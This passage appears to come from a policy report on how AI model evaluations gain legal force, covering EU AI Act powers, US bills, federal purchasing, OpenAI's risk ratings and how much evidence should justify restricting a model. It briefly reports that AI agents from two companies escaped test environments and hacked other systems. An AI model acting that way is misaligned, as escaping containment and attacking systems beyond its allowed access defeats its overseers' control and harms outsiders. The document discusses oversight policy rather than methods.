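After informing a board of member states, the Commission can demand documents from the provider. It can also evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

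The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

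The Act allows, but doesn't require, the Commission to act on an alert. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a company might argue that an agent's escape from an internal test falls outside the law.

On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, so the Commission didn't need a scientific alert to learn of the problem.

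### Bills before the US Congress

American lawmakers have made three main proposals to give official evaluations legal force, but none has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The proposals differ in what happens if an evaluation is missing or inconclusive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a delayed or inconclusive evaluation would count against the developer. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so more would depend on the regulator's judgement of each model.

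The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, which could give a court reason to examine an evaluation long after the model's release. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Those conditions would have given Anthropic's customers much of what they lacked in June.

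### Government purchases

A government can also use evaluations to decide what to buy. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, runs USAi, an AI platform for federal staff. Under an agreement GSA announced, the US centre helps GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. The two bodies also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

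The agreement matters because general benchmarks are a poor guide to many government jobs. Suppose an agency wants a model to summarise a million benefit claims a year. It would learn more from a trial on 200 past claims than from the model's score on science questions. If 10 of the trial summaries had serious errors, the agency could expect about 50,000 like them a year.

The announcement's stated goal is to help agencies adopt AI faster, and it doesn't set a pass mark. An agency could therefore buy a model that did badly on the test or turn down one that did well. The results affect purchases only if officials read them and have time to act on them.

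Purchasing rules can enforce political preferences as well as safety standards. The White House fact sheet accompanying the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mentions a 2025 order against federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas". A developer that wants government contracts may change its model for all its customers, even though no law requires it to.

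### Company risk ratings

Developers can respond to an official finding without waiting for a law. OpenAI assesses its models under its own Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version has two main levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

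OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and UK AISI said its results on the simulated network Zero Energy supported that rating. The test fits the definition of Critical fairly well, but it had no active defenders and contained a setup error, so it is less convincing as evidence about "hardened" targets.

OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the rating and decides what follows from it. It can rewrite its framework, and an outsider who thinks a rating is too low has nobody to appeal to. An outside test makes it harder for the company to understate a danger. If OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra below Critical, it would have had to explain the Zero Energy result. But this check depends on UK AISI publishing the result, which no law requires UK AISI to do.

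### How much proof should governments require?

Stephen Casper and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies control much of the evidence about their own products. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

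Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that scientific understanding, not hype, should guide policy. They also want policy to help produce evidence faster through testing before release, greater disclosure by companies, protection for outside researchers and monitoring of harm after release.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since both favor laws that make companies disclose more. The main difference is that Casper and colleagues worry more about governments waiting for proof that never comes, while Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policy that goes further than the science supports. The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports both concerns, because the government took a drastic step on evidence it never published and had no established public procedure for checking an urgent warning.

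The longer a restriction lasts, the more proof it should require. Suppose that suspending a model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and that if a reported danger is real, the suspension will prevent a $2 billion attack. If testers need three days to check the report, the suspension costs $60 million and is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real is above 3%. If they need 18 days, it costs $360 million and the chance must be above 18%.

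Whether a suspension is worthwhile also depends on what attackers could do without the model. If there is a 90% chance that they would carry out the same attack with a rival model, the suspension prevents only $200 million of expected damage. The three-day suspension is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 30% chance that the danger is real, and the 18-day one is never worthwhile. The House members' question about other models was therefore important, and Anthropic's comparison deserved an official check.

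Governments could reasonably demand documents on a mere suspicion, suspend a model for a few days on a credible report, and require much stronger evidence for anything longer. The EU's rules already take a similar approach, requiring "reason to suspect" for an alert and "serious and substantiated concern" for an order to reduce a risk. Officials might keep renewing a temporary measure, so an automatic expiry date would help, especially if the government had to show new evidence to an independent judge before each renewal. The judge could review secret evidence in private.

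### Openness, reply and correction

| Route | What the public can see | Who can respond | How someone can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | Mostly press reports and Anthropic's account | Anthropic through talks; customers through the courts | The commerce secretary or a court can end it |
| June framework | The executive order, but not the framework or tests | Participating developers, on unpublished terms | No published procedure |
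| EU alert | The legal steps and powers | The provider, before a fine | The Commission can change course; the court can cancel a fine |
| Federal purchasing | The agreement's aims | Suppliers, under ordinary contract rules | The agency can retest or change supplier |
| Company rating | The company's framework and safety reports; some outside tests | Outside evaluators, but only through criticism | The company can change its rating |

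The EU route protects developers best, but it could take months, and a dangerous model might cause harm in the meantime. A purchasing mistake is the easiest to contain, because it affects one agency's work and leaves the model available to everyone else. Even so, Rothrock estimated that changing models mid-project set Legion back by weeks.

The export-control order was the fastest route and one of the least open. It was corrected in 18 days, but only after the developer of one of the world's leading models had sent staff to Washington and made several promises. A smaller company might not have got the meetings. The need for speed may justify withholding the reasons for an order on the day it takes effect, but not after it has ended. By 30 June Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and described it in public. Two months later, according to Rothrock, the government still hadn't disclosed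 its criteria for suspending or restoring the models.
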